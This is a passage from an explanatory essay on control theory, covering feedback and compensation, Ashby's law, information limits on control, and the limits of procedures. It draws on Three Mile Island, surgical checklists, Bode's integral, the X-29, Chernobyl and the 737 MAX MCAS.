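The bracket contains the drift that compensation did not prevent, and feedback has to correct only that. With half the heater broken, this drift is 0.05 degrees per minute. Dividing it by kc, which is now 0.25, gives a steady error of 0.2 degrees, compared with 0.4 for feedback alone.

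The table compares the methods on the 5-degree day, with c at 5. It shows the initial rate of cooling for compensation alone and the steady error for the other methods.

| Conditions | Compensation alone | Feedback alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything as expected | no drift | 0.2 degrees | 0 |
| Half the heater broken | 3 degrees an hour | 0.4 degrees | 0.2 degrees |
| Window open | 2 degrees an hour | 0.27 degrees | 0.07 degrees |
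| Outdoor thermometer stuck at 20 degrees | 6 degrees an hour | 0.2 degrees | 0.2 degrees |

Compensation doesn't have to be accurate to be useful when combined with feedback. It reduces the steady error as long as it supplies some heat, but less than twice the amount required. If a faulty outdoor thermometer read −10 on the 5-degree day, compensation would supply twice the required heat and the room would settle 0.2 degrees too warm, an error as large as the one feedback leaves on its own. An even lower reading would make the combination worse than feedback alone.

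If the feedback controller has integral action, it removes the steady error in all four cases. Compensation then makes the temporary dip smaller. With half the heater broken, it cuts the dip from 0.27 degrees to about 0.14.

For a room like this one, it therefore makes sense to keep the feedback and also compensate for any large disturbance that is easy to measure.

### Requisite variety

Neither method can succeed if the controller has too few responses. In the earlier table of heater settings, a controller can hold the room at 20 degrees in the three milder kinds of weather. On the coldest day, even the highest setting heats the room to only 15 degrees, so better information wouldn't help.

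Ashby's law of requisite variety, which he summarises as "variety can destroy variety", generalises this. No temperature appears twice in a column, so each setting can produce a given temperature, such as 20 degrees, in at most one kind of weather. Three settings can therefore produce it in at most three kinds of weather, and a fourth kind must produce a different temperature. In general, if there are r disturbances and c responses, and no response gives the same outcome for two disturbances, there must be at least r/c different outcomes.

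He stresses that the law is a fact about tables, so no new device could overturn it. He compares it to the fact that four objects can form a square while three cannot. The law gives only a minimum number of outcomes and doesn't ensure that they are good. With just the 1.5- and 2-kilowatt settings, a controller could limit the room to two temperatures and still miss the target every day, with 25 degrees on the two milder days and 15 on the two colder ones.

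Responses also have to come in time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a heating system too weak to keep a room warm in a blizzard, and says that a system lacks "temporal variety" if it can't respond quickly enough. The paper also applies Ashby's law to what a system will do rather than what it can do. A heater with twenty settings has an effective variety of two if its control switch never selects the other eighteen.

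When some disturbances are more likely than others, entropy is a better measure of variety than a simple count. Let H(D), H(R) and H(E) be the entropies of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes. H(R|D) is how uncertain the response remains when the disturbance is known. Ashby's law becomes

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

The law follows from combining three relations. First, the joint entropy of D and R equals both H(D) + H(R|D) and H(R) + H(D|R), so these two sums are equal. Second, H(E|R) is at least H(D|R), because no outcome appears twice in a column, so for any given response the outcomes are at least as varied as the disturbances. Third, H(R) + H(E|R) is the joint entropy of R and E, which cannot exceed H(R) + H(E).

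If the four kinds of weather in the table are equally likely, H(D) is 2 bits. A controller that always chooses the best setting uses 1 kilowatt a quarter of the time, 1.5 kilowatts another quarter and 2 kilowatts the remaining half, so H(R) is 1.5 bits. The weather completely determines the response, so H(R|D) is zero, and by the law the outcomes must have an entropy of at least 0.5 bits. Their actual entropy is 0.81 bits, since the room is at 20 degrees three quarters of the time and at 15 degrees the rest of the time.

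Varied responses help only if they match the disturbances. A controller that chose its settings at random would have plenty of variety, but H(R|D) would equal H(R), so the two terms would cancel and the minimum would return to 2 bits.

*Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014), which applies the law to living bodies, calls H(R|D) a lack of requisite knowledge. It also extends the law by subtracting a term for buffering, which is the system's absorption of disturbances without any action by the controller. For example, thick stone walls buffer a room against temperature changes between day and night.

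The quantity H(R) − H(R|D) is the mutual information between the disturbance and the response, or how many bits of information you learn about one by knowing the other. Ashby concluded that a controller's ability to regulate can't exceed its capacity to transmit information. In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, a later paper reprinted in 1991, he relates the law to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message.

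An exercise in his textbook applies this to a general facing ten enemy divisions, each of which can vary its manoeuvres by a million bits a day. The general's intelligence comes from ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day in a code that carries 2 bits per letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the 10 million the general would need to counter every manoeuvre.

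### What a measurement is worth

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a related limit on how much measuring a system can improve control of it. Let X be the system's state before the controller acts and C the action that the controller chooses. ΔH_open is the largest reduction in the state's entropy that the controller could achieve without measuring anything, and ΔH_closed is the reduction it achieves with a measurement. Then

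ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

where I(X;C) is the mutual information between the state and the action. Each bit of information from the measurement can therefore remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

Touchette and Lloyd give a short proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. Once the controller has used its measurement to choose an action, the remaining uncertainty about the state is H(X|C). From then on, the controller can do no more than one that measures nothing, so it can reduce the remaining uncertainty by at most ΔH_open. The measurement itself accounts for the difference between H(X) and H(X|C), which is I(X;C). The proof requires ΔH_open to be the largest reduction possible from any starting distribution, because a measurement changes the distribution the controller starts from.

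Their simplest example is a system that is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1, with a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. Without a measurement, neither action makes the final state more predictable. With a perfect sensor, the controller can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the system always ends at 0. The sensor supplies one bit of information, and the entropy falls by one bit. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the system ends in the wrong state 10% of the time. The sensor then supplies only 0.53 bits, and the entropy falls by the same amount.

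How much a measurement helps also depends on what the controller can do. If the controller had an action that set the state to 0 regardless of its previous value, it could remove the full bit of uncertainty without a sensor.

The bound covers one measurement followed by one action, whereas a thermostat measures and acts continually. Touchette and Lloyd explain that the formula does not apply directly to continuous time, and suggest a version that accounts for the controller's past actions. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the multi-step version "very weak" because it leaves out how earlier measurements relate to the current action. Entropy also does not measure how far the state is from its target. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis to a wider class of cost functions.

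A single-step calculation shows why a controller should not always correct the full error it measures. Touchette and Lloyd consider a proportional controller with a noisy sensor. Suppose that a room's temperature varies around its set point with a variance of 1, in degrees squared, and that the thermometer's noise also has a variance of 1. If the controller corrects the full measured error, it replaces the real error with the thermometer's error, so the variance is still 1. If it corrects half the measured error, the variance falls to 0.5. This is the largest reduction possible with the half a bit of information that the measurement contains about the temperature.

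## When do pre-written procedures fail, and when do they work?

The heating timetable has one setting for one kind of weather, but most procedures cover several situations. They amount to a table with a situation and an action in each row, and the user has to decide which row applies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes emergency procedures at nuclear power stations in much the same way. Operators diagnose the situation through a fixed series of checks, then select the matching procedure and follow it.

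Suppose the occupant of the heated room pins up a table of three heater settings: 1.5 kilowatts for a 5-degree day, 2 kilowatts for a freezing day, and 2 kilowatts for a 5-degree day when the window is stuck open. Each setting brings the room to 20 degrees, but the table can still fail in several ways.

A table of heater settings can fail because it doesn't cover the situation. On a freezing day with the window stuck open, the room needs about 2.7 kilowatts, but both rows that seem to apply give 2 kilowatts, which leaves the room at 15 degrees. The occupant may also choose the wrong row, for example by not noticing the open window on a 5-degree day. And if half the heater's elements have burnt out, the setting in the right row no longer has its usual effect.

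A wrong diagnosis does no harm if the rows for the actual cause and the mistaken one contain the same action. For example, an occupant who thinks the weather is making the room cold, when the cause is an open window, will still set the heating to the correct 2 kilowatts.

### How the table grows

The freezing day with an open window combines two problems that the table covers only separately. Such combinations make complete tables impossible to write. If a plant can have 20 different faults, a table of single faults needs 20 rows. Pairs add 190 rows and groups of three add 1,140. A table covering every combination, from single faults to all 20 at once, needs 1,048,575 rows. If it matters which fault came first, the number of pairs doubles to 380. By Ashby's law of requisite variety, a table with too few different responses must leave some situations uncorrected.

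A procedure can leave out a combination of faults if treating each fault separately works well enough. In the heated room, the freezing weather and the open window each require an extra half kilowatt. Adding both to the usual 1.5 kilowatts gives 2.5, which keeps the room at nearly 19 degrees, and most people would accept that. This fails when the treatment for one fault makes another worse.

### Three Mile Island

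On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania lost much of its cooling water while its operators believed it had too much. The water carried heat away from the core at 500 to 600 degrees Fahrenheit (about 260 to 315 Celsius), and high pressure kept it from boiling. The pressurizer, a tank of water and steam, maintained that pressure. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *An Extremely Small Malfunction and Then Something Terrible Happened* (1979) explains that operators learned to watch the water level in this tank, taking a high enough level to mean that the reactor had enough water and a low level to mean that it needed more.

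The accident began when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Without that water, the steam generators couldn't take enough heat from the reactor's water, so the pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opened. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the valve no longer had the electrical power that opened it, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed.

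Within two minutes the steam generators had boiled dry. The reactor's water heated up and expanded, which raised the water level in the pressurizer. The pressure then dropped sharply, and emergency pumps automatically began injecting about 1,000 gallons of water a minute while the level kept rising.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that training had conditioned the operators to keep the water in the pressurizer at a specified level. They feared that the system was "going solid", meaning that it was filling completely with water, with no cushion of steam to absorb changes in pressure, so they cut the water injection to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and suffered severe damage. The Commission concluded that leaving the injection at its original rate would have prevented this damage, even with the valve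 stuck open.

The level misled them because water was escaping through a hole at the top of the pressurizer. In normal operation the pressurizer is the only place in the circuit that contains steam, so its level shows how much water the whole circuit holds. As water escaped, the pressure fell until water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil. The steam pushed water into the pressurizer, so the level there stayed high while the total amount of water fell. The gauge measured that level correctly, but the level no longer showed whether the core was covered.

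The operators had wrongly chosen a row of the table for too much water instead of one for a leak. Official planning also gave some kinds of leak more attention than others. The President's Commission criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal body that licenses reactors, for concentrating on accidents in which a large pipe breaks.

The accident was also a failure of feedback. The operators acted to correct an error in the water level, which made the danger worse. A procedure that links actions directly to symptoms therefore isn't automatically safer than one that requires a diagnosis, because its safety depends on which symptoms its author chose.

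### From events to symptoms

Before the accident, emergency procedures were mostly event-based. The crew worked out what kind of accident they had, such as a broken steam pipe, and followed the script for it. If they misdiagnosed the accident, they followed the wrong script, and an accident with several causes might have no script.

After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry developed symptom-based procedures. The human-factors researcher Massaiu explains that these let a crew restore and maintain the plant's safety functions without finding out what caused the trouble. A safety function is something the plant must keep doing whatever has gone wrong, such as keeping the nuclear reaction shut down, cooling the core, or maintaining a "heat sink" (somewhere for the core's heat to go). In the procedures that many American plants use, one crew member checks a chart for each function and gives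 the function a colour from green to red based on the readings. If the heat sink is red, the crew follows the procedure for restoring it, whether the cause is a failed pump, a closed valve or a loss of power.

This makes the table much shorter, because a huge number of fault combinations produce only a few kinds of failing function. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a technical report on the new approach, concludes that it could in theory produce effective guidelines, but raises the concern that quite different accidents can share the same symptoms. The shorter table puts such accidents in the same row, even if they need different treatment.

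Symptom-based procedures are partly feedback, since the crew acts when a reading crosses a limit and then checks the reading again. Many steps also contain a smaller feedback loop. The left column gives an action or check with its expected result, and the right column, headed "Response Not Obtained", gives an alternative if that result doesn't appear. Unlike the occupant following the heating table, the crew can therefore discover that an action has stopped working.

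But the actions are still pre-written, and whoever wrote them had to assume which pumps would be running and what a given reading would mean. The new procedures also kept scripts for particular accidents, such as a leak of reactor coolant, and crews still choose among these using a series of diagnostic checks.

### Crews in a simulator

*An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994), written for the NRC, tested whether operators can handle an emergency just by reading the procedures accurately and finding the right controls. Two power stations included the experiment in their regular retraining. Up to 11 crews from each station, usually of four or five people, took part in two emergencies on a full training simulator. The researchers videotaped the crews and looked for actions and remarks that no step in the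 procedures called for. They analysed 38 performances.

The researchers designed the emergencies so that the procedures would be inadequate. The results therefore show what crews do in that situation, but not how often it occurs in real plants.

The first emergency was a leak from the high-pressure reactor circuit into a low-pressure cooling system that extends outside the containment building. A relief valve on the low-pressure system released water into a tank inside containment, and the tank burst. The resulting radiation made the accident look like an ordinary leak inside the building, so the crews were directed to the procedure for that kind of leak. At the first station, one step of this procedure read "try and identify and isolate the leakage", without explaining how.

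Eight of the 11 crews found a single explanation that fitted all the symptoms. Two concluded that there were two separate leaks, and one had only a vague idea of where the problem was. Crews studied pipework diagrams and printouts of past alarms to trace where the water could be going. Ten considered closing a valve that might have stopped the leak. Six closed it immediately, and four waited, mostly because no procedure told them to close it.

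The second station had a procedure for exactly this kind of leak, but eight of its nine crews had no approved way to reach it. In most cases, the step leading to it was a check for radiation in a neighbouring building, and the radiation arrived only after the crew had passed that step. The rules gave them no reason to go back. Three of the eight consulted the procedure anyway, on their own judgement.

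Some readings also had two possible meanings. In one step, operators had to check whether the pressure in the steam generators was "stable or increasing", and a crew that answered no had to restart the procedure. The step was meant to detect a broken steam line, but the pressure also falls when operators deliberately cool the plant. At the first station, six crews reached this step with the pressure falling. Five of them called it stable because they knew they had caused the fall. Their answer was literally false but served the purpose of the step.

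One crew at the second station got caught in a loop. With the injection pumps running, the pressure rose slightly, so the crew was directed to another procedure, where they had to turn most of the pumps off. The pressure then fell, so they had to return to the first procedure and turn the pumps on again. Roth and colleagues note that this could have continued indefinitely. Each decision was a response to a measurement, but the plant alternated between two states without getting any closer to the cooldown it needed. The crew's technical adviser saw the pattern and suggested leaving the pumps off, so that the pressure would be falling when they next reached the step that had diverted them. An expert on the procedures later preferred turning the pumps back on and ignoring the diversion. Either solution required the crew to understand why the steps were there.

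### When two treatments conflict

The second emergency resembled Three Mile Island. The plant's steam generators lost their entire water supply, and the procedure for restoring the heat sink required the crew to open the pressurizer's relief valve and then close it. The control panel showed the valve as closed, but it was leaking. The pressure fell, but the level in the pressurizer eventually rose.

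At the first station, five of the eight crews worked out that steam was escaping from the pressurizer. All five considered closing a second valve to block the leak, and four closed it. One crew saw every important symptom but looked for a separate cause for each, and never found the leak.

An earlier step had blocked automatic emergency injection, and in most cases the researchers let the leak continue to see whether the crews would start injection by hand. The only guidance was a warning that manual injection "may be required if conditions degrade". Injection would have helped replace the lost water but could have delayed the recovery of the heat sink. Leaving combinations of faults out of a table does the most harm when, as here, the treatments for two faults interfere with each other.

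In the discussions afterwards, six of the eight crews said they could not act until the plant reached an explicit limit in the procedures, such as a water level of 40% in the reactor vessel. The simulation ended before the level fell that far (the lowest was 76%), so nobody knows whether they would have waited that long. Waiting may have been defensible, given the risk to the heat sink. But few crews discussed that trade-off, and most did not realise that the warning left the decision to them.

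At the second station, crews got water back to the steam generators using a different set of pumps. The rules then required them to return to their earlier procedure. Some of its steps were written for the usual arrangement of pumps, and following them literally would have cut off the water again. The official background documents covered this situation and called for "some judgment" from the operator, and most crews correctly skipped the unsuitable steps.

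Crews also made errors of judgement. Two of the crews that decided against emergency injection had a leaking valve and at first attributed its symptoms to the cooling of the plant. In each version of the two emergencies, at least one crew had serious difficulty identifying and responding to the problem. So the study doesn't support replacing procedures with improvisation. Roth and colleagues found that most crews in the first emergency kept working through the procedures while they investigated, because they needed to reach the cooldown steps quickly.

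Understanding the situation also helped crews follow the procedures correctly. Three crews missed an instruction to switch to another procedure, but within two steps each came to a check that made no sense for the plant's condition and went back to find the mistake. Another crew caught an error in the printed procedure, which directed them to the script for a ruptured steam generator tube if there was no sign of a rupture.

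### Plans as resources

In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman had already argued that people don't carry out plans the way a machine runs a program. She studied people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. Its designers had based the instructions on a plan of what each user would be trying to do. The machine could detect only a few of the user's actions, such as opening a cover, so when a user misunderstood an instruction, the machine often continued as if all was well.

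Suchman concluded that a plan is a resource for action and doesn't determine the action in detail. In her best-known example, a canoeist about to go down some rapids may study the water and plan a route between the rocks. Once in the current, the canoeist relies on skill in handling the boat. The plan still helps by putting the canoeist in a good position to use that skill.

In *Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation* (1993), the psychologists Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied that a planning system can revise its plan as it takes in new information about its surroundings, so people who adapt may still be following plans. On this view, Suchman's criticism applies only to rigid plans.

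The reply is right that plans can include ways of responding to surprises, as the "Response Not Obtained" column does. But somebody has to foresee the surprise to write that column, and the crew caught between two procedures had reached a point it didn't cover. In that case, the simulator results fit Suchman's description well. They fit less well where crews waited for an explicit limit, because those crews treated the procedure as binding even though it gave them discretion. How far a plan determines what people do evidently depends partly on what they think they are allowed to do.

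### Surgical checklists

Procedures are much more likely to work when the same actions are right almost every time. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, some checked before anaesthesia, some before the first incision and the rest before the patient leaves the operating room. They include confirming the patient's identity, checking that the patient has received any antibiotics needed, and counting the instruments and sponges. The team doesn't have to diagnose anything to know that the checklist applies. The main danger is that busy people will forget a step they already know.

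*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 treated afterwards, at eight hospitals in eight countries. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of serious complications fell from 11% to 7%. The study had no comparison group, so part of the change could be due to other improvements during the same period, or to staff knowing that researchers were watching them.

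A much larger study found almost no benefit. After Ontario required its hospitals to report on their use of checklists, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared operations at 101 of them in the three months before and the three months after each adopted a checklist, more than 200,000 operations in all. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference small enough to be chance, and the complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

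Ontario's patients were less likely to die in the first place, which left less room for improvement. That can't fully explain the contrast. Deaths in the eight hospitals fell by nearly half, while the Ontario estimate, even allowing for its uncertainty, rules out a fall of much more than a fifth. Another likely reason is how the hospitals used the checklist. In the eight-hospital study, local teams trained the staff, and the share of patients who received all six basic safety measures rose from 34% to 57%. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but the study did not observe whether teams made the checks.

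Later evidence is more favourable than the Ontario result. Haugen and colleagues (2015) ran a trial at two Norwegian hospitals in which surgical departments started using the checklist in random order, which makes it easier to separate the checklist's effect from general improvement over time. Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5%, although the overall fall in deaths could have been due to chance. In South Carolina, Haynes and colleagues (2017) found that deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at 14 hospitals that completed a checklist programme, and rose slightly at the state's other hospitals. Participation was voluntary, so the 14 hospitals may have been keener to improve than the rest.

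Checklists can also help in an emergency if their writers foresaw it. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, Arriaga and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated crises, such as cardiac arrest and severe bleeding. Each team used checklists in some crises and worked from memory in others. The teams missed 6% of the essential steps with the checklists and 23% without them. The researchers chose crises that the checklists covered, while those in the nuclear study chose emergencies that the procedures covered badly.

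## What must still be known for feedback to work?

A feedback controller needs no table of faults like the ones in a reactor control room, and it can hold a room near 20 degrees without a figure for the heat loss. But its designer must still know that its action moves the measured quantity in the right direction and that the result shows up in the measurement soon enough. The designer must also know that the controller has enough power to outweigh the disturbance and that its sensor measures the thing that matters.

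### Direction

In the heated room, k is the rate at which one unit of heat warms the air and c is the controller's gain. If k is 0.1 and c is 5, their product is 0.5 per minute, so any departure from the settled temperature shrinks by about 39% every minute.

Suppose someone replaces the heater with a heat pump and leaves it in cooling mode. When the controller calls for heat, the room gets colder, so k is now −0.1. A departure from the set point now doubles about every 1.4 minutes instead of shrinking, because the colder the room becomes, the harder the machine cools it. Raising the gain, which normally reduces the error, makes it grow faster.

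The sign of k therefore matters far more than its size. When half the heater's elements burnt out, k halved and the steady error rose only from 0.2 to 0.4 degrees. A designer who doesn't know the sign can sometimes find it by trial, but the sign can also change while the system is running. This happened at Three Mile Island, where cutting water injection was normally the right response to a high water level in the pressurizer but became the wrong one once steam was escaping.

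### Delay

Now suppose the controller's readings come from a wireless thermometer and arrive two minutes late. When the room reaches the right temperature, the controller is still responding to the error from two minutes ago, so it overshoots.

Write K for the product kc, T for the delay, and e for the difference between the error and its settled value. Then

de/dt = −K·e(t − T)

Whether the overshoots die away depends only on KT. To find the limit, look for a swing that repeats for ever at the same size, such as e = cos(ωt). Its rate of change is −ω·sin(ωt), and the equation requires this to equal −K·cos(ωt − ωT). A cosine delayed by a quarter of a cycle is a sine, so the two sides match when ωT = π/2 and ω = K. Combining these gives

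KT = π/2, or about 1.57

At this value the correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late, so it pushes the error away from zero for half of each swing and back toward zero for the other half. The swings shrink if KT is smaller and grow if it is larger.

In the heated room, K is 0.5 per minute and T is 2 minutes, so KT is 1. The temperature swings after a disturbance, but each swing is less than a quarter the size of the one a full cycle earlier, so the room soon settles.

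Then an electrician fits a heater twice as powerful. This doubles k to 0.2 and raises KT to 2, so any small swing nearly doubles every seven and a half minutes. If the machine could cool the room as well as heat it, a swing of 0.1 degrees would pass 15 degrees within an hour, unless the machine reached full power first. An ordinary heater does less harm because it can't cool a warm room, only switch off. On a 5-degree day, the temperature would settle into a cycle of roughly eight minutes, between about 0.25 degrees below the set point and 0.1 degrees above it.

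Unexpected changes can make feedback fail too. The same controller kept working after losing half its heater, but it can't handle a change that looks like an improvement. The designer doesn't need an exact value for k, since with this gain and delay the loop is stable for any k between zero and 0.157. But someone has to know that k will stay in that range, and a steady temperature record may give little sign that k is about to leave it.

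Delay also limits accuracy. With a two-minute delay, K has to be less than 0.785 per minute to keep KT below π/2. The steady error under proportional control is the heat loss divided by K, so on a 5-degree day it can't be smaller than about 0.13 degrees. Integral action would remove that error, but because it responds to past error, the system would tolerate less delay.

Engineers normally keep well away from the stability limit. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's gain could rise before the swings stopped dying away. The phase margin is the extra lag that would have the same effect, measured in degrees, with 360 to a full cycle. Specifications for military aircraft typically require a gain margin of 6 decibels (a factor of two) and a phase margin of 45 degrees. For the delayed room, both requirements amount to keeping KT below π/4, half the stability limit. At a KT of 1, the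 room's phase margin is only 33 degrees, which is below the 45 degrees required for the aircraft.

### Bode's integral

Even a stable loop can make some disturbances worse. Hendrik Bode, who worked on feedback amplifiers, published the mathematics in 1945.

Imagine a disturbance that rises and falls regularly, such as the draught from a door that people keep opening and closing. The sensitivity, |S(jω)|, is the size of the resulting error with feedback divided by its size without feedback, for a disturbance of frequency ω. A sensitivity of 0.2 means that feedback has removed four fifths of the error, while a sensitivity of 3 means that feedback has tripled it. If the controller and the controlled system are both stable on their own, Bode's integral is

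∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0

taken over all frequencies from zero to infinity. The logarithm is negative where feedback helps and positive where it does harm, so the two have to cancel. If feedback halves the error across one band of frequencies, it must double the error across another band of the same width, or increase it by less across a wider one.

The formula requires a linear system whose properties don't change over time and a stable closed loop. The response of the whole loop must also fall off faster than 1/ω at high frequencies. The heated room without any delay doesn't meet this last condition, and in its equations feedback reduces disturbances at every frequency. Feedback can't do this in a real room, because real heaters and thermometers lag behind fast changes. Adding a pure delay to the room's equations also brings the integral to zero.

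With the two-minute delay and KT at 1, feedback cuts the effect of a disturbance that repeats every hour to about a fifth of what it would be with the heater at a constant setting. But it increases the effect of disturbances that repeat every 4 to 17 minutes. The worst case is a disturbance that repeats about every nine minutes, such as visitors opening the door, when the temperature swings are three times as large as they would be without feedback.

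The control engineer Gunter Stein called the quantity in the integral "dirt", because a designer can move it around but never get rid of it. In *Respect the Unstable*, the published version of a 1989 lecture, Stein (2003) also explains why a designer can't make the harm negligible by spreading it thinly over the infinite range of high frequencies. The loop would have to respond in a precise way over a very wide range of frequencies, and physical equipment doesn't. Above some frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth, parts bend, motors lag and the designer's equations stop being accurate, so nearly all the harm has to fit below that frequency.

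### An unstable aircraft

A heated room is stable, since with the controls fixed it drifts towards some temperature and stays there. A stick balanced on a fingertip is unstable, because a slight lean makes it lean further. For systems like this, Bode's integral has a positive total:

∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the unstable rates)

When nothing corrects a small deviation, it grows in proportion to e^(pt), where p is the unstable rate. If there are several unstable rates, the formula adds them. In an unstable system, the harm must exceed the benefit, and the excess is larger when deviations grow faster.

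For a stick of length L with its weight at the top, p is √(g/L), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so shorter sticks fall faster. Stein assumes that a person can control a stick reliably at frequencies up to about 2 cycles per second. On that assumption, the minimum sensitivity rises steeply for sticks shorter than about a foot and a half (45 centimetres). This is why people can balance a broom but not a pencil.

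Stein's main example is the X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its lift acted ahead of its centre of gravity, so if the nose rose a little, the extra lift pushed it up further. The designers accepted this instability because it made the aircraft more efficient at supersonic speeds. The instability was much worse below the speed of sound, where p reached about 6 per second, so a deviation would double in about 0.12 seconds. Stein compares flying the X-29 by hand to balancing a one-foot stick.

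The integral shows how good any controller for this aircraft could be. Suppose that the sensitivity rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁, the highest frequency at which the aircraft needs good control. It then stays at a peak value M up to the available bandwidth Ωₐ, and is 1 beyond that. Putting this shape into Bode's integral and solving for M gives

M = exp[(πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ]

For the X-29, Ω₁ was 3 radians per second and Stein put Ωₐ at 40, so the peak M is about 1.7. A stable aircraft with the same equipment would have a peak of 1.08. The X-29's peak was too high to guarantee the usual margins, and an idealised controller built on this shape reached a phase margin of only 35 degrees, short of the required 45. Several design teams spent years looking for a controller that met the requirement, and none found one. The X-29 flew only because its sponsors relaxed the specification, and it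 completed 374 test flights without an accident.

NASA's Jared Grauer checked this calculation against detailed models of the aircraft in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (2025). Grauer agrees that 40 radians per second was a suitable figure. Stein had attributed the limit to the bending of the fuselage and the sampling rate of the computers, but Grauer attributes it mainly to the motors that moved the control surfaces, in combination with the control program. Part of the program compensated for lag and raised the available bandwidth from about 25 to 40 radians per second, so the limit depends partly on the controller, whereas Stein had argued that it depended only on the hardware.

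Grauer also tried the method on the X-59, a newer supersonic aircraft. It is about half as unstable as the X-29, but its structure starts to flex at about half the frequency, so controlling it isn't much easier. He concludes that the formula gives useful insight into the trade-off but is too imprecise for designing a controller. The integral itself still held in all three versions of one X-29 controller that he checked, equalling π times the unstable rate, as Bode's mathematics requires.

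### Enough power, soon enough

When a heater is too weak for the weather, the room gets cold, but it warms up again when the weather improves. A lack of power has worse consequences in an unstable system.

If a quantity x grows at a rate px when nothing acts on it, and a controller can push it back at a rate of at most U, then once x exceeds U/p it grows faster than the controller can reduce it. From then on, full power only slows the growth, even if the original disturbance has gone. The designer has to ensure that no disturbance or operator command can take x past that point. A delay lowers the safe limit, because x keeps growing until the controller responds.

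Speed limits on the equipment can have a similar effect. An aircraft's control surfaces can move only so fast, and they fall behind when the controller calls for a large, rapid movement. An aircraft can therefore respond well to small commands and become unstable after slightly larger ones. This happened to the Saab JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter that was about half as unstable as the X-29. A prototype crashed while landing in February 1989 because of oscillation that involved the limits of its control surfaces. Saab redesigned the control program, but a second Gripen crashed in August 1993 for similar reasons, and Saab redesigned the program again, this time successfully.

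Stein interprets the 1986 Chernobyl disaster in the same way, though he warns that his account is greatly simplified. At low power, more steam in the reactor's tubes strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced still more steam. At normal power, other effects outweighed this one and kept the reactor stable. The operating rules therefore prohibited running it for long below 700 megawatts of heat.

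On the night of the accident, the power fell far below that limit during preparations for an electrical test. The operators raised it to 200 megawatts by pulling out control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. Eventually only six to eight rods remained in the reactor, although the rules required at least 30. The operators also disabled circuits that would have shut the reactor down automatically.

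The test reduced the flow of steam to a turbine, and steam began to build up in the reactor. The automatic controller detected the rise in power and inserted all three of its available banks of rods at full speed. Stein describes this as "too little control authority, applied too slowly". He estimates p at 1.5 to 2 per second, so the power was doubling about every 0.4 seconds. It reached an estimated 100 times the reactor's rated output. In 1992 the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group reported that the rods had also acted in the wrong direction at first. Their lower ends had graphite sections, which strengthened the reaction in the bottom of the core when the rods entered from the fully raised position.

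### What the sensor measures

A feedback controller holds its sensor's reading near the set point. This is useful only to the extent that the reading follows the quantity people care about.

In Kennaway's example, a candle warms the thermostat and the room stays about 5 degrees too cold, although the thermostat is working perfectly. Integral action would not help, because it removes the difference between the reading and the set temperature, and the air around the thermostat is already at the set temperature. A larger heater wouldn't help either. To fix the problem, somebody has to notice that the room is cold and find the candle.

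Another of Kennaway's exercises shows how a controller's own actions can stop a measurement from tracking what it was meant to measure. A doctor's practice has a target of keeping its waiting list for appointments within four weeks. It can meet this target by refusing to book anyone more than four weeks ahead, but patients then wait just as long as before, because they have to keep calling until a place becomes free. Kennaway says this actually happened in Britain's National Health Service.

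The two failures need different remedies. Moving the thermostat away from the candle fixes the first. The doctor's practice needs a target that measures something closer to what patients experience, such as the time between first asking for an appointment and seeing a doctor. The length of the book may have been a good guide to waiting times until the target gave staff a reason to shorten it without reducing the waits, and counting the pages more accurately would not change that.

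### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the 737 MAX, a false reading went to a controller with enough power to crash the aircraft. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed its handling at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. A vane on each side of the aircraft measured the angle of attack. If the angle exceeded a limit while a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It moved the tail back once the angle had fallen far enough. MCAS used only one of the two vanes on any one flight.

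On 29 October 2018, the left vane on Lion Air flight 610 read 21 degrees too high. At one point it read 18 degrees while the right vane read minus 3. Mechanics had fitted the left vane the day before, and their installation test had missed the fault. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six and a half minutes. The captain repeatedly reversed the movement with the switches on his control wheel, but each time this stopped MCAS for only five seconds, because the reading was still too high. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to cancel the movements. The aircraft dived into the sea off Java, killing all 189 people on board.

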